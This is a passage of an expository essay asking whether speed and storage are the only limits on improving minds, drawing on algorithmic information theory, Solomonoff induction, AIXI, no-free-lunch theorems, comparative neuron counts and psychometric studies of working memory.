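Hutter's own algorithm avoids the large multiplying factor. It starts with an exact specification of a problem or a program that solves it, perhaps slowly. One of his examples is multiplying two n × n matrices. The standard method takes about 2n³ operations, and a known alternative takes a number that grows as n^2.81. If some method needed only about n² log n operations, Hutter's algorithm would take at most five times as long as that method, plus a fixed delay, even if nobody had discovered the method.

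The algorithm runs three processes at the same time:

- Process A gets 10 per cent of the computing time. It goes through all possible proofs in a formal system, looking for proofs that a program always gives the same answer as the original and finishes within a stated time bound. It adds each such program to a list.
- Process B also gets 10 per cent. It calculates the time bound of each listed program for the input at hand and keeps track of the program with the lowest bound.
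- Process C gets 80 per cent. It runs the best program found so far for one step, then starts again and runs the best program for two steps, then four, then eight, until a program finishes.

Suppose process B has found a program that needs at most t steps. Process C may run out of steps just before finishing it in one round, so the next round could be nearly 2t steps long. Each round is twice as long as the one before, so all the rounds together take less than 4t steps. Because process C gets only 80 per cent of the time, the total is at most 5t steps.

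The full bound also includes the time it takes to find the program. For a program p and an input x, it is

time ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p,

where t_p(x) is the proven limit on the running time of p. Neither d_p nor c_p depends on x. But d_p doubles with every extra bit in p or in the program that calculates its time bound, and c_p slightly more than doubles with every extra bit in the proof. A proof of 1,000 bits is only about 125 characters long, yet it makes c_p greater than 10^300 steps. A computer that had performed a billion steps a second since the Big Bang would have completed about 4 × 10^26.

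Hutter's algorithm comes close to what the cost version requires. When the time bound is quick to calculate, its constant factor is about 5 for large enough problems of a given type. But nobody will ever meet a problem large enough to make c_p unimportant. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous", though he hopes that careful use could make the approach practical, as researchers have done with Levin's search.

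The algorithm also applies only to well-defined problems. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) defines these as problems whose solutions can be formally proved correct and have provable, quickly computable time bounds. Matrix multiplication qualifies, but explaining consciousness does not, because nobody has even a slow program guaranteed to produce the right explanation, or an exact specification of what the right one would be. Much of science is poorly specified in this way, and Hutter writes that his theorem "does not help at all" for such problems.

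In *Mathematical definition of “intelligence” (and consequences)* (2006), Warren Smith constructs an algorithm that is eventually as intelligent as any other in every dimension at once. He thinks this makes intelligence "one dimensional" again in a considerable sense. His result concerns what happens in the limit, so it conflicts less with Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view than it seems to. He admits that the obvious versions of the algorithm are useless in practice because of their "enormous constants of inefficiency". Two minds could therefore be equally intelligent in the limit and still have very different strengths on every problem they ever face.

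### Problems with no best method

Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved this in 1967 with what is now called Blum's speed-up theorem. It implies, for example, that there is a problem where, for every program that solves it, another is exponentially faster. On all but finitely many inputs, if the first program takes 2^t steps, the second takes at most t. The second program can be improved on in the same way, and so on forever.

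The improvements can't continue forever on any single input, because a program must take at least one step. Each new program may have more exceptions than the last, and these could include every input anyone will ever care about. Hutter adds that the programs in such a sequence get longer and that no program can generate the whole sequence. His own algorithm avoids the problem by ignoring any program without a proof of correctness.

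Blum's theorem means that no mind could have the best possible method for every problem. For any program that solves one of Blum's problems, another program is faster by more than any constant factor. This doesn't refute the speed-and-storage claim, because the faster program might be content that a mind using the slower one could learn. The problems in Blum's proof are also artificial, and the theorem doesn't show that problems people care about behave this way.

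### Does the cost matter to philosophy?

In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argues that the time needed to work something out can matter philosophically as well as practically. A defender of the reach version might hold instead that time is only a practical matter if humans could understand the thing eventually. Aaronson's example is the largest prime number known at the time, 2^43,112,609 − 1, which has almost 13 million digits. "The next prime after that" also picks out exactly one number, and a simple program would find it eventually. But hardly anyone would say that we knew the next prime, because we had no fast way to write out its digits, as we did for the first.

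Aaronson also discusses a program that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a table. With a 50-character keyboard, there are about 10^1,699 possible conversations of 1,000 characters, far too many for any table that could fit in the universe. A program of realistic size that talked equally well would need a much more efficient method. That method is the most interesting thing about the smaller program, and we miss it if we know only that both programs could produce the same replies.

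His argument does not refute the reach version, which explicitly allows unlimited time, but it does suggest that this version leaves out much of what people mean by understanding. For example, a person who needs ten thousand years to work out whether it will rain tomorrow may have a correct theory, but cannot use it to make that prediction.

One objection to relying on complexity theory is that it often describes the hardest cases, which may be rare. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every version of the travelling salesman problem, and many computer scientists believe there isn't one. But in 2006, David Applegate and colleagues found a route through 85,900 points from a computer chip design and proved that no route was shorter. People also seldom need the very shortest route. In 1976, Nicos Christofides found a fast method whose routes are never more than 50 per cent longer than the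 shortest, provided that a detour through another city never shortens a journey.

This is a good reason to doubt that hard problems in complexity theory mark the limits of what minds can understand. But it doesn't answer the objection to the practical version of the claim. Trying every order takes 30! checks on easy maps as well as hard ones, so the comparison with the Held–Karp method doesn't depend on the worst case. When typical problems are easier than the worst ones, it is usually because they have regularities that a good method can exploit. A mind better at noticing those regularities would then have an even greater advantage over one that is only faster.

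## Learning from evidence: starting assumptions and data

A salesman planning a route already has all the distances and needs only a good method. A mind that learns from experience must also draw conclusions that go beyond what it has observed. Two flexible learners with equal speed and storage can observe the same events and still disagree about what comes next.

Suppose two learners watch someone toss a coin that lands heads every time. Each considers only two hypotheses, that the coin is fair and that it has two heads. The first learner starts out treating them as equally likely. The second thinks two-headed coins are rare and starts with odds of a million to one that the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of two heads, because a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a fair one to produce it. After ten tosses, the first learner's odds are 1,024 to 1 that the coin has two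 heads. The second learner's odds are still almost 1,000 to 1 that the coin is fair, and it would take another ten heads to make them even.

Thinking faster would not help the second learner, because both learners have already worked out exactly what the tosses imply given their starting weights. These weights are a learner's prior. A prior that a mind is born with is part of its structure, because nothing it learns later can change where it started. Neither prior is better in every setting. The first learner does well among conjurors, but with ordinary coins it will often mistake a short run of heads for a trick.

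### No learning without assumptions

A learner cannot avoid the problem by starting without a prior. According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a basic lesson of machine learning is that every learning method needs restrictive assumptions, which let it succeed in some circumstances and make it fail in others. The best-known results of this kind, David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorems, imply that if every possible set of outcomes is equally likely, all learning methods do equally well, on average, on cases they have not yet observed.

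For example, suppose a learner has seen the bits 0 and 1 and must predict the third. The whole sequence is either 010 or 011, and if these are equally likely, any prediction has a one in two chance of being right. If all longer sequences are also equally likely, the same is true after a thousand zeros in a row, so a learner who expects the pattern to continue does no better than one who expects it to break.

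Hernández-Orallo (2019) points out in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* that general intelligence would be impossible in such a world. He describes an alternative: treating problems as programs. There are infinitely many programs, so they can't all have the same positive probability, because the total would exceed one. Some must be more likely than others, and a learner whose prior favours those will do better on average.

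The world doesn't seem to satisfy the theorems' assumption. If every sequence of images were equally likely, almost everything anyone saw would look like the static on an untuned television. Predicting the future from the patterns we have seen assumes that the world will go on having them, and many philosophers think nobody can justify that assumption without relying on it.

The no-free-lunch theorems matter even for a mind that needs to perform well only in most environments. If all sequences count equally, most have no pattern, and nobody can predict most of them. Such a mind can therefore succeed only if some environments count for more than others, and choosing how much each one counts amounts to choosing a prior. A LessWrong post, *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, is too quick to dismiss the theorems as uninteresting on the grounds that a mind doesn't need to perform well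 in every environment.

The theorems do not support the speed-and-storage claim either. Under them, all learners predict equally well only in a world where extra speed and storage would also be useless for prediction. In a world with patterns, how well a learner predicts depends on which patterns it expects.

### A prior over every program

In 1964, the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every pattern a computer can produce. His method, now called Solomonoff induction, predicts a sequence of symbols as follows:

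1. Choose a universal machine and consider every program for it. Write the programs so that no complete program is the beginning of another, which keeps their total weight from exceeding one.
2. Give each program of *l* bits a weight of 2^−*l*, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
3. Discard every program whose output disagrees with the symbols observed so far.
4. Predict each possible next symbol in proportion to the total weight of the remaining programs that print it next.

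Suppose the sequence so far is 010101 and only two remaining programs have any noticeable weight. One is 10 bits long and alternates 0 and 1 forever. The other is 15 bits long and prints 010101 followed by only 1s. The first has 2^5, or 32, times the weight of the second, so the method predicts a 0 next with probability 32/33, or about 97 per cent.

No computer can carry out the method exactly, because some programs run forever without printing anything, and Turing's limit rules out a general test for them. A computer can calculate a series of approximations that converge on the right prediction, but as Sterkenburg explains, there is no guarantee that each will be closer than the last. No computable mind could therefore fully match Solomonoff induction, even with unlimited time.

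The ideal allows more than one rational prior, which leaves room for differences in structure, because the length of a program depends on the language of the universal machine. A language with a single symbol for "alternate 0 and 1 forever" makes that program very short, while another language might need a page of instructions. Two ideal learners that use different languages therefore start with different priors.

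### The cost of a different language

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. Let U and V be two universal languages, and let *c* be the length in bits of a program that lets U run anything written for V. Anything with a description of *k* bits in V has a description of at most *k* + *c* bits in U, namely that program followed by the V description. The same argument works in the other direction, perhaps with a different constant, and *c* can stand for the larger of the two.

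Log loss is a standard measure of prediction error. If a learner gave probability *p* to the symbol that came next, its loss is −log₂ *p* bits. The loss is one bit when *p* is 1/2, two bits when *p* is 1/4, and zero when *p* is 1. Since the probabilities of successive symbols multiply, the learner's total loss on a sequence *x* is −log₂ P(*x*), where P(*x*) is the probability it gave to the whole sequence before seeing any of it.

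For every program written for V that prints *x*, U has a matching program that is *c* bits longer and has 2^−*c* times the weight. Adding up the weights gives

P_U(*x*) ≥ 2^−*c* · P_V(*x*).

Taking logarithms and reversing the signs gives

loss_U(*x*) ≤ loss_V(*x*) + *c*.

*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) gives essentially this derivation. The bound does not depend on the length of *x*, so the total extra loss is at most *c* bits however long the sequence is. Given endless data, the learner that started with the worse language catches up in average loss per symbol, which supports the reach version of the claim.

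With limited data, the theorem's guarantee is useful only if *c* is small enough. Suppose a learner sees a million observations of one bit each. If *c* is 100, its extra loss averages at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per observation, which is negligible. If *c* is 10^9, the theorem allows an average extra loss of up to a thousand bits per observation. Someone who ignored the evidence and gave every bit a probability of one half would lose only one bit per observation, so the guarantee is worthless. At one observation a second, the learner would see a million observations in less than twelve days but would need almost 32 years to see a billion, and only after that would the theorem's limit on its average extra loss fall below one bit.

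Nobody has measured *c* for two real minds. The human genome contains about six billion bits, so an inborn difference of a billion bits is conceivable, although much of the genome has nothing to do with learning. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual loss might be far smaller. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) acknowledges that the constant can be large enough to rule out any finite-time guarantee that holds regardless of the machine.

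Sterkenburg warns that the phrase "up to a constant" is "not innocuous". For any two fixed languages, the difference in description length per symbol shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, two languages can be chosen to make the difference as large as desired. A mind's situation is more like this second case, because it has a finite life and meets one particular stretch of the world. On that stretch, the learner whose language gives the shorter description will make less prediction error, as *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction* (2024) notes.

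Defenders of the speed-and-storage claim can reply that a learner with a poor prior could learn a better one, but the learner still has to start with some assumptions, and it needs more data if they are bad. Young describes an ideal learner that starts with a prior over priors. For each new sequence, it gives more weight to the priors that predicted earlier sequences well. Its average extra error shrinks to zero as the collection of sequences grows. But Young also proves that this scheme is equivalent to Solomonoff induction, and its total extra error is limited only by how complex the true source is according to the prior over priors.

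For short sequences, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends the simpler remedy of using what people already know. A few pages of a physics textbook may replace thousands of observations, though this doesn't help the first person to investigate a subject.

The prior matters even more for real minds, because they only approximate an ideal learner. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, consider a learner whose total loss, averaged over environments weighted by the prior, exceeds the ideal learner's by at most η bits. In an environment with prior weight *w*, the ideal learner's total error is of order log(1/*w*), but approximation can add an error of order η/*w*. If *w* is one in a billion and η is a thousandth of a bit, then, ignoring constants, the ideal learner's error is about 30 and approximation could add about a million.

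This can happen because a learner might guess at random after some very unlikely series of observations. Averaged over all environments by their prior weights, this adds error only of order η, since the learner almost never meets that series, but it is disastrous in an environment that always begins that way. More speed and storage might make η smaller, so part of this problem fits the claim that only speed and storage limit further improvement. In the example, however, η would have to shrink a millionfold to bring the possible added error down to about one, while a learner whose prior gave the environment a reasonable weight would never have risked such a large error.

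### When the learner must act

The invariance theorem assumes that a learner receives the same observations whatever it predicts. Most minds have to act, and their actions affect what they observe. Hutter designed a theoretical agent, AIXI, for this situation. It puts a universal prior on all computable environments and chooses the actions with the greatest expected future reward.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no general invariance theorem is possible for AIXI. One of its examples is the "dogmatic prior", which gives a high probability to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a certain fixed policy, but gives no more reward once the agent departs from it.

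Suppose the agent can pull one of two levers each day. The left lever gives a reward of 0.02, and the right lever would give 1, the maximum. The agent starts out 99 per cent sure that pulling the right lever even once would end all rewards forever. If that belief is wrong, the agent can get at most 1 a day, so its expected reward from choosing the right lever is at most about 0.01 a day. It therefore pulls the left lever.

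Both hypotheses predicted the same result from pulling the left lever, so the result is not evidence for either, and the agent has no reason to choose differently the next day. It will pull the left lever every day for the rest of its life, and no increase in its speed or memory will make it try the other one. A teacher could not persuade it to, because as long as it keeps to its policy, both hypotheses make anything the teacher says equally likely. So patience and a very large notebook would not help this agent learn what Egan's aliens had to tell it about the right lever.

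A small *c* does not prevent this. For the prior in this example, the program that lets the bad machine emulate a good one can be only seven bits long. That handicap would hardly matter to a learner that only watched and predicted, but it can be permanent for an agent, because the agent never collects the evidence that would correct it. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI still learns to predict the results of its own policy correctly, so the agent with the levers would be right about the left one.

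A defender could deny that such an agent is a flexible learner, since it can't acquire any skill that requires pulling the right lever. Leike and Hutter say we should consider the universal machines in their proofs unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another and found that no stable ranking exists. Less extreme priors would only delay exploration, but a long delay is enough to count against the practical version of the claim.

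Another remedy is to add a rule that makes the agent explore. One such agent eventually does as well as possible on average, whatever universal machine it starts with. But it must sometimes take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. However fast the agent is, its designers must still decide whether to accept that risk, and how often.

### Intelligent according to which machine?

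The same difficulty affects attempts to measure intelligence. Hutter and the computer scientist Shane Legg proposed a score that adds up the rewards an agent would earn in all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same universal machine as the test. But Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI can score close to the minimum if it uses a different machine from the test. They also show that, for some choice of the test's machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

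In *What The F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), the AI researcher Michael Timothy Bennett argues more broadly that claims about how intelligent software is by itself are pointless, because changing the hardware or environment can reverse the result. He writes an agent's success as f₃(f₂(f₁)), where f₁ is the software, f₂ is the hardware that turns the software into behaviour, and f₃ is the environment that determines whether the behaviour succeeds. For example, a program that sends the signal "left" at the right moment steers a car well only if the hardware turns the wheels to the left. Bennett calls the idea of a purely software mind "computational dualism", after Descartes, who thought that the pineal gland mediates between mind and body.

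Bennett is right that no program is optimal regardless of what interprets it, but that doesn't make every interpreter equally good. We can't choose the actual environment, and some combinations of software and hardware learn much more than others from the same experience in it. If anything, his argument counts against the speed-and-storage claim, because two machines could run the same software at the same speed, with the same memory, and still differ in how well they succeed if they connect the software to the world differently.

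### Can one simple learner be enough?

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) makes it less likely that the right prior is so short and simple that any flexible learner either has it or could easily adopt it. Legg considers programs that read the beginning of a sequence of bits and guess the next bit, with unlimited time, storage and data. Such a program learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

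For any such predictor, there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. One can produce it by running the predictor and writing down the opposite of each guess. For example, suppose a predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 when they are tied. It first guesses 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0. The bits are now tied, so it guesses 0 again and the third bit is 1. The result is the simple alternating pattern 101010..., and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

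A program can generate the opposing sequence by running the predictor and reversing each guess. The sequence's complexity, meaning the length of its shortest program, is therefore barely greater than the predictor's. So a predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. Legg shows that about *n* + 2 log₂ *n* bits are enough.

This seems to contradict the reach version. If a learner's built-in program is 10,000 bits long, there is some sequence of only slightly greater complexity that it will never learn to predict, however much of the sequence it sees. A learner with a longer program could predict that sequence perfectly. Both learners have unlimited time and storage, so the difference between them is in their structure.

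The contradiction holds only if the shorter learner works alone. If somebody gives it the program that generates the sequence, it can run that program and predict every bit. Legg says the learner lacks special information that it can't learn from the sequence. Another mind could share that information, as it could share the values of the Busy Beaver function.

Legg's paper also contains a better reply, which is that a simple learner can acquire complexity from data. A short program can learn to predict any block of digits that repeats forever by storing the block. If the block is a million random digits long, the program's memory ends up containing far more information than the original program did. Similarly, an infant can learn a language without a learning rule that contains the grammar of every language.

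The sequences that defeat simple learners are also very strange. Legg describes a short predictor that, after seeing *n* bits, runs every program of up to *n* bits for 2^(*n*+1) steps and predicts the next bit of the first program whose output matches what it has seen. From some point on, it correctly predicts any sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2^*n* steps to compute once *n* is large enough. A sequence that defeats it must therefore keep exceeding that limit, which is about 2 × 10^90 steps at the 300th bit. It is hard to see how anyone could meet such a sequence in nature.

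The result therefore only slightly weakens the reach version as a claim about the actual world, but the short predictor is useless in practice because after only 100 bits it may already need about 6 × 10^60 steps. Like Levin's universal search, it would have to try programs in a much better order to finish within a lifetime.

Designers may not be able to find the most powerful predictors by mathematics alone. Legg proves that in any consistent, sufficiently strong formal system, nobody can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity once that complexity exceeds some limit. He estimates the limit at around 1,000 for reasonable systems. Anyone building a more general learner would have to test it, which requires data.

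### Observations that thought cannot supply

Data is plausibly a third limit on cognitive improvement, alongside speed and storage. A faster mind can draw more conclusions from its observations, and one with more storage can keep more observations, but neither speed nor storage supplies observations that nobody has made. If no trace remains of how many people stood in a certain square at noon one day in 1350, no amount of thought will recover the number.

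New observations often take a fixed amount of time, however quickly researchers think. A study of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes five years. Suppose exactly one of about a million hypotheses is true, and each experiment takes a year and gives a yes or no answer. A learner that always finds an experiment that halves the remaining hypotheses needs 20 years, while one that tests them one at a time needs about half a million years on average. Thinking a million times faster would not shorten either search, because each experiment would still take a year.

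Speed can help indirectly. A faster mind has more time to choose its next experiment carefully, and it may find the answer in old records that others have misread. A large organisation could also test many hypotheses at once, though that takes laboratories as well as thought. Simulations can replace some experiments, but only when the learner already knows the relevant laws well enough to program them.

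Bennett describes an artificial general intelligence as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. It would have to plan useful experiments, learn about cause and effect, and balance gathering knowledge against using it. He thinks better hardware has removed an earlier bottleneck in AI, and that the bottlenecks are now energy and the number of examples systems need. To show why the number of examples matters, he imagines two learners watching the same three demonstrations of how to mend a table. Both can then mend tables perfectly, but the one that learns more from each example can also mend something it has not seen, such as a chair.

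The AI researcher François Chollet builds this into his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, taking into account what a system already knew and how much experience it needed. On this definition, two systems that play a game equally well may differ greatly in intelligence if one practised for an hour and the other for a century. Bennett objects that Chollet's measure still depends on an interpreter because it uses program length. A definition also can't settle whether redesigning a mind would improve it. But under Chollet's definition, one learner can be better than another in a way that does not reduce to operations per second or bits of memory.

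Limited data can affect some learners more than others, although defenders might answer that it affects all of them alike because the limit is on what the world provides and not on the mind. The same amount of data may be available to everyone, but some learners need more of it. If the person with the two-headed coin stops after ten tosses, one of the two observers has good reason, given its starting assumptions, to believe that the coin has two heads, while the other still believes that it is fair.

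## Evidence from human and animal minds

Humans, apes and birds differ in how much they can understand, so comparing them provides some evidence about whether speed and storage are the only limits on further improvement. If human abilities come from having more neurons of the same kind, arranged in much the same way, then adding speed and storage to one design has already produced large gains. If they come from a way of reasoning that an ape could not have gained from any number of extra neurons, then a change of structure has mattered at least once. Psychologists have also measured how closely reasoning ability correlates with memory and speed among people.

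### Counting neurons

An African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a human's, so brain size alone does not explain why humans reason better. Biologists have often looked instead at how much larger a brain is than expected for the animal's body weight, and humans rank first by that measure. But capuchin monkeys rank above gorillas by the same measure, although gorillas do better on cognitive tests (chapter in Striedter, Avise and Ayala, eds., *In the Light of Evolution*, 2013).

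Herculano-Houzel (2009) argues in *The Human Brain in Numbers* that the number of neurons is a better guide. Her laboratory turns brain tissue into a liquid in which the cell nuclei float, counts the nuclei in small samples, and uses a stain to tell neurons from other cells. Within each group of animals, brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N roughly as M ∝ N^a, where a is 1.55 for rodents and 1.06 for primates. Ten times as many neurons therefore make a rodent's brain 35 times heavier but a primate's only 11 times heavier. A capuchin's 52-gram brain holds 3.7 billion neurons, while the 75-gram brain of a capybara, a giant rodent, holds 1.6 billion.

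By these rules, a rodent brain weighing 1.5 kg, about the weight of a human brain, would have 12 billion neurons, and a primate brain of that weight would have 93 billion. The human count was 86 billion. Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain, remarkable for its number of neurons but consistent with the rules for primates.

The count of 86 billion neurons is uncertain. Goriely (2024) points out in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that it comes from the brains of only four men, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the average of 86.1 ± 3.182 × 8.1/√4, or roughly 73 to 99 billion. The only other study he found, of five elderly women, gave an average of 67 billion. Their brains were lighter, averaging 1.29 kg, but the scaling rule for primates still predicts about 81 billion neurons at that weight. The rule for rodents predicts only about 11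 billion, so the human brain remains much closer to the primate rule.

It also matters where the neurons are. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, counted 257 billion neurons in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about 6 billion in the rest of the brain. Humans have 12 to 16 billion neurons in the cortex alone, against 6 to 11 billion in whales or elephants, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. Two biologists, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke, had proposed in 2005 that the number of cortical neurons and the speed at which nerves conduct signals best matched the intelligence of different species. They did so before anyone had counted the elephant's cortical neurons,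 which suggests that the measure wasn't chosen just to rank humans first.

Having more neurons is fairly close to having more storage and speed, because more neurons can hold more information and, by working at once, perform more operations per second. But we can infer little from a neuron count about how the neurons connect, which varies with brain size. In larger primate cortices, a smaller share of neurons sends fibres to distant regions. Herculano-Houzel also accepts that particular arrangements of the brain may contribute to human thought.

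Herculano-Houzel's comparison with other primates is also consistent with a change of structure. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Most people would say that the step from gorillas to humans made a much bigger difference to what the animals can understand. She suggests that abilities may grow exponentially with the number of neurons, perhaps with thresholds. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if humans had also acquired a new way of reasoning.

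### More capacity, or a new kind of reasoning

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, argue that a general increase in information capacity explains human language, tool-making, mathematics and understanding of other minds. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They think humans needed no new way of reasoning and no special adaptation for each ability.

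They predict that other species will partly succeed at tasks thought to be uniquely human and will do worse than humans at very simple ones. In one task, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90 per cent accuracy, and monkeys needed 3,508. Cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 203 trials, and six-year-olds needed 96. In tests of memory for sequences of taps, baboons reliably managed only three or four items, while humans managed up to six.

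A small difference in memory can determine whether a learner finds a pattern. The sequence ABAB repeats AB, but neither AB nor ABA shows this, so a learner that can hold only three items can't discover the repetition. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a program that looks for a rule shorter than the data it describes. For sequences of fewer than four or five items, there was generally no shorter rule, so even an ideal learner could do no better than memorise the sequence. They also cite theorems showing that a computer with more memory can solve more problems, but that a second tape doesn't change what a Turing machine can compute. These results fit the reach version well, though an extra tape can greatly reduce the number of steps.

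The animal experiments support the speed-and-storage claim less directly. An animal that needs eleven times as many trials to learn a rule does not necessarily perform fewer operations per second or hold less information. A chimpanzee might remember every trial but draw weaker conclusions from each one because of its inborn learning rule, which would be a difference in structure. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is hard to measure directly. As long as researchers infer it partly from how fast animals learn, "capacity" may include some of the structure that the claim treats as unimportant.

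Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*, argue that the human mind differs in kind from those of other animals. Preschool children understand that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse. The two pairs look nothing alike, so the children are comparing the roles that the things play. Penn and colleagues think that other animals can learn about relations they perceive, but that only humans can systematically reason about relations between those relations. They also think that neither language nor culture can fully explain the difference.

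Some well-known experiments seem to show otherwise. In one type of test, an animal sees a pair of identical objects, AA, and has to choose BB over CD. If it sees two different objects, EF, it has to choose GH over JJ. Apes have passed this test, and baboons and pigeons have passed a version with larger groups of objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal can pass without any concept of sameness by choosing the display that looks as varied as the one it was shown.

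An experiment by Joël Fagot and colleagues (2001) supports this reply. They trained two baboons and two people on displays of 16 icons that were either all alike or all different, and both species learned to match new displays correctly. When the researchers reduced the sample to two icons, the people's performance hardly changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but fell to chance when they were different. Entropy, a measure of variety, explains this drop. A display of n different icons has an entropy of log₂ n bits, and a display of identical icons has none. Sixteen different icons therefore have 4 bits and two have only 1, which is harder to tell from zero.

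This result is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the capacity account, because two icons should strain memory less than sixteen. Cantlon and Piantadosi could answer that the baboons judged overall variety because they lacked the capacity for a more exact comparison. But that answer would be more convincing if baboons learned the exact rule when they started training with a lighter memory load.

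If a task depends on roles, Penn and colleagues would expect an animal to fail however few items are involved, while Cantlon and Piantadosi would expect it to succeed if there were few enough items to remember. Cantlon and Piantadosi's best evidence comes from a bonobo that learned to understand spoken English alongside a human child. The bonobo could tell "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", in which the same two things swap roles. It struggled with "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly", which mainly adds one more thing to remember. This favours their capacity account, but it is only one animal, and Penn and colleagues could say that the bonobo had learned a rule about word order that it could not apply elsewhere. A better experiment would keep the number of items fixed and vary only whether the solution depended on their appearance or their roles.

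Learned content may also explain part of the gap between human and animal minds. *Taking symbols for granted?* (Lupyan, 2008) asks whether external symbols such as words produce the gap. *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (Wasserman, 2008) suggests that animals might reason better about relations if they had the experiences that prepare human children to do so. Chimpanzees that have learned tokens for "same" and "different" find it easier to compare relations. *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap may also look wider than it was when it evolved, because our closest relatives are extinct.

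Greater capacity and a new arrangement of the brain could also have evolved together. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of research on the front of the brain, finds that monkeys and humans share the basic processes behind planning and reasoning, but that working memory is much more developed in humans. Working memory takes up most of the side of the prefrontal cortex in rhesus monkeys but has shifted towards the back in humans, which may have made room for more abstract thought.

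A chimpanzee that learns to find the odd wooden block has acquired a skill in a domain it was not built for, which is what being a flexible learner means. If that is enough, and Penn and colleagues are right, some flexible learners lack a kind of reasoning that others have, and the reach version is false. Defenders of the speed-and-storage claim can again reply that apes are not flexible learners, but they then need a stricter threshold, such as Egan's mastery of abstract reasoning.

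If Cantlon and Piantadosi are right, the claim is more plausible, but it also allows for more improvement than it seems to, because more capacity could bring new kinds of understanding. They think some patterns are already too long or complex for humans. Most people can't follow the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed" on first hearing. With a pencil, they can work out that the mouse saw the chef, the chef attacked the senator and the senator laughed. In this case, at least, Egan's notebook substitutes for a larger working memory.

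### Working memory, speed and reasoning

Differences between species need not have the same causes as differences between people. In each of three studies that *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews, some people had about twice as many cortical neurons as others, or more. Yet Herculano-Houzel warns against inferring that people with bigger brains are smarter, and cites a study that found no significant correlation between brain size and general cognitive ability within families.

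Psychologists can compare people more directly. To measure working memory, they might ask someone to remember a list of words while checking sums. To measure reasoning, they might ask which shape completes a pattern. In 2005, Phillip Ackerman, Margaret Beier and Michael Boyle combined the results of many such studies in *Working Memory and Intelligence*. They found an average correlation of about 0.48 between working memory and general intelligence. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, which is about 23 per cent.

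Two groups replied in the same year that the figure was too low. Michael Kane, David Hambrick and Andrew Conway reanalysed 14 sets of data and found a typical correlation of 0.72 between working memory and reasoning, which means the two share about 52 per cent of their variation. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues reanalysed the data Ackerman's group had used and found a correlation of 0.85, which means about 72 per cent is shared.

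Much of the dispute is about whether to compare single tests or what several tests have in common. A memory test that uses numbers also measures how comfortable someone is with numbers. Suppose a memory test and a reasoning test each correlate at 0.7 with the ability they are meant to measure, and the two abilities correlate at 0.8. If nothing else links the tests, their scores will correlate at only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.39. The higher estimates are therefore probably closer to the true correlation between the abilities, although they depend on which tests researchers group together.

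Processing speed is less closely related to intelligence. In a 2008 review of 172 studies, Leah Sheppard and Philip Vernon found an average correlation of about 0.24 between intelligence and measures of mental speed such as reaction time. Differences in measured speed therefore account for only about 6 per cent of the variation in intelligence, though single tests of speed have the same problem as single tests of memory.

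A correlation below one leaves room for other influences, but does not show that they are structural. If working memory statistically accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in reasoning, the other 48 per cent could come from knowledge, practice, motivation or an inborn learning rule. The 52 per cent does not all reflect storage either. People who reason well may find better ways to group the items in a memory test, and people who are good at ignoring distractions may do well on both kinds of test without being able to store more items.

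Even a perfect correlation between intelligence and measures of speed and storage would not prove the speed-and-storage claim, because studies of people can show only the effects of differences that exist among them. For example, the number of legs explains none of the differences in marathon runners' times if every runner has two, but changing that number would matter a great deal. If all healthy people share the same basic mental structure, that structure can't explain why some reason better than others, but a different structure might still allow much better reasoning than any human's.

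### Seventy-nine digits

Practice can greatly improve a person's score on a memory test without enlarging working memory. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon described a student who practised repeating random digits after hearing them once. At first he could repeat about seven, like most people. After more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half, he could repeat about 79.

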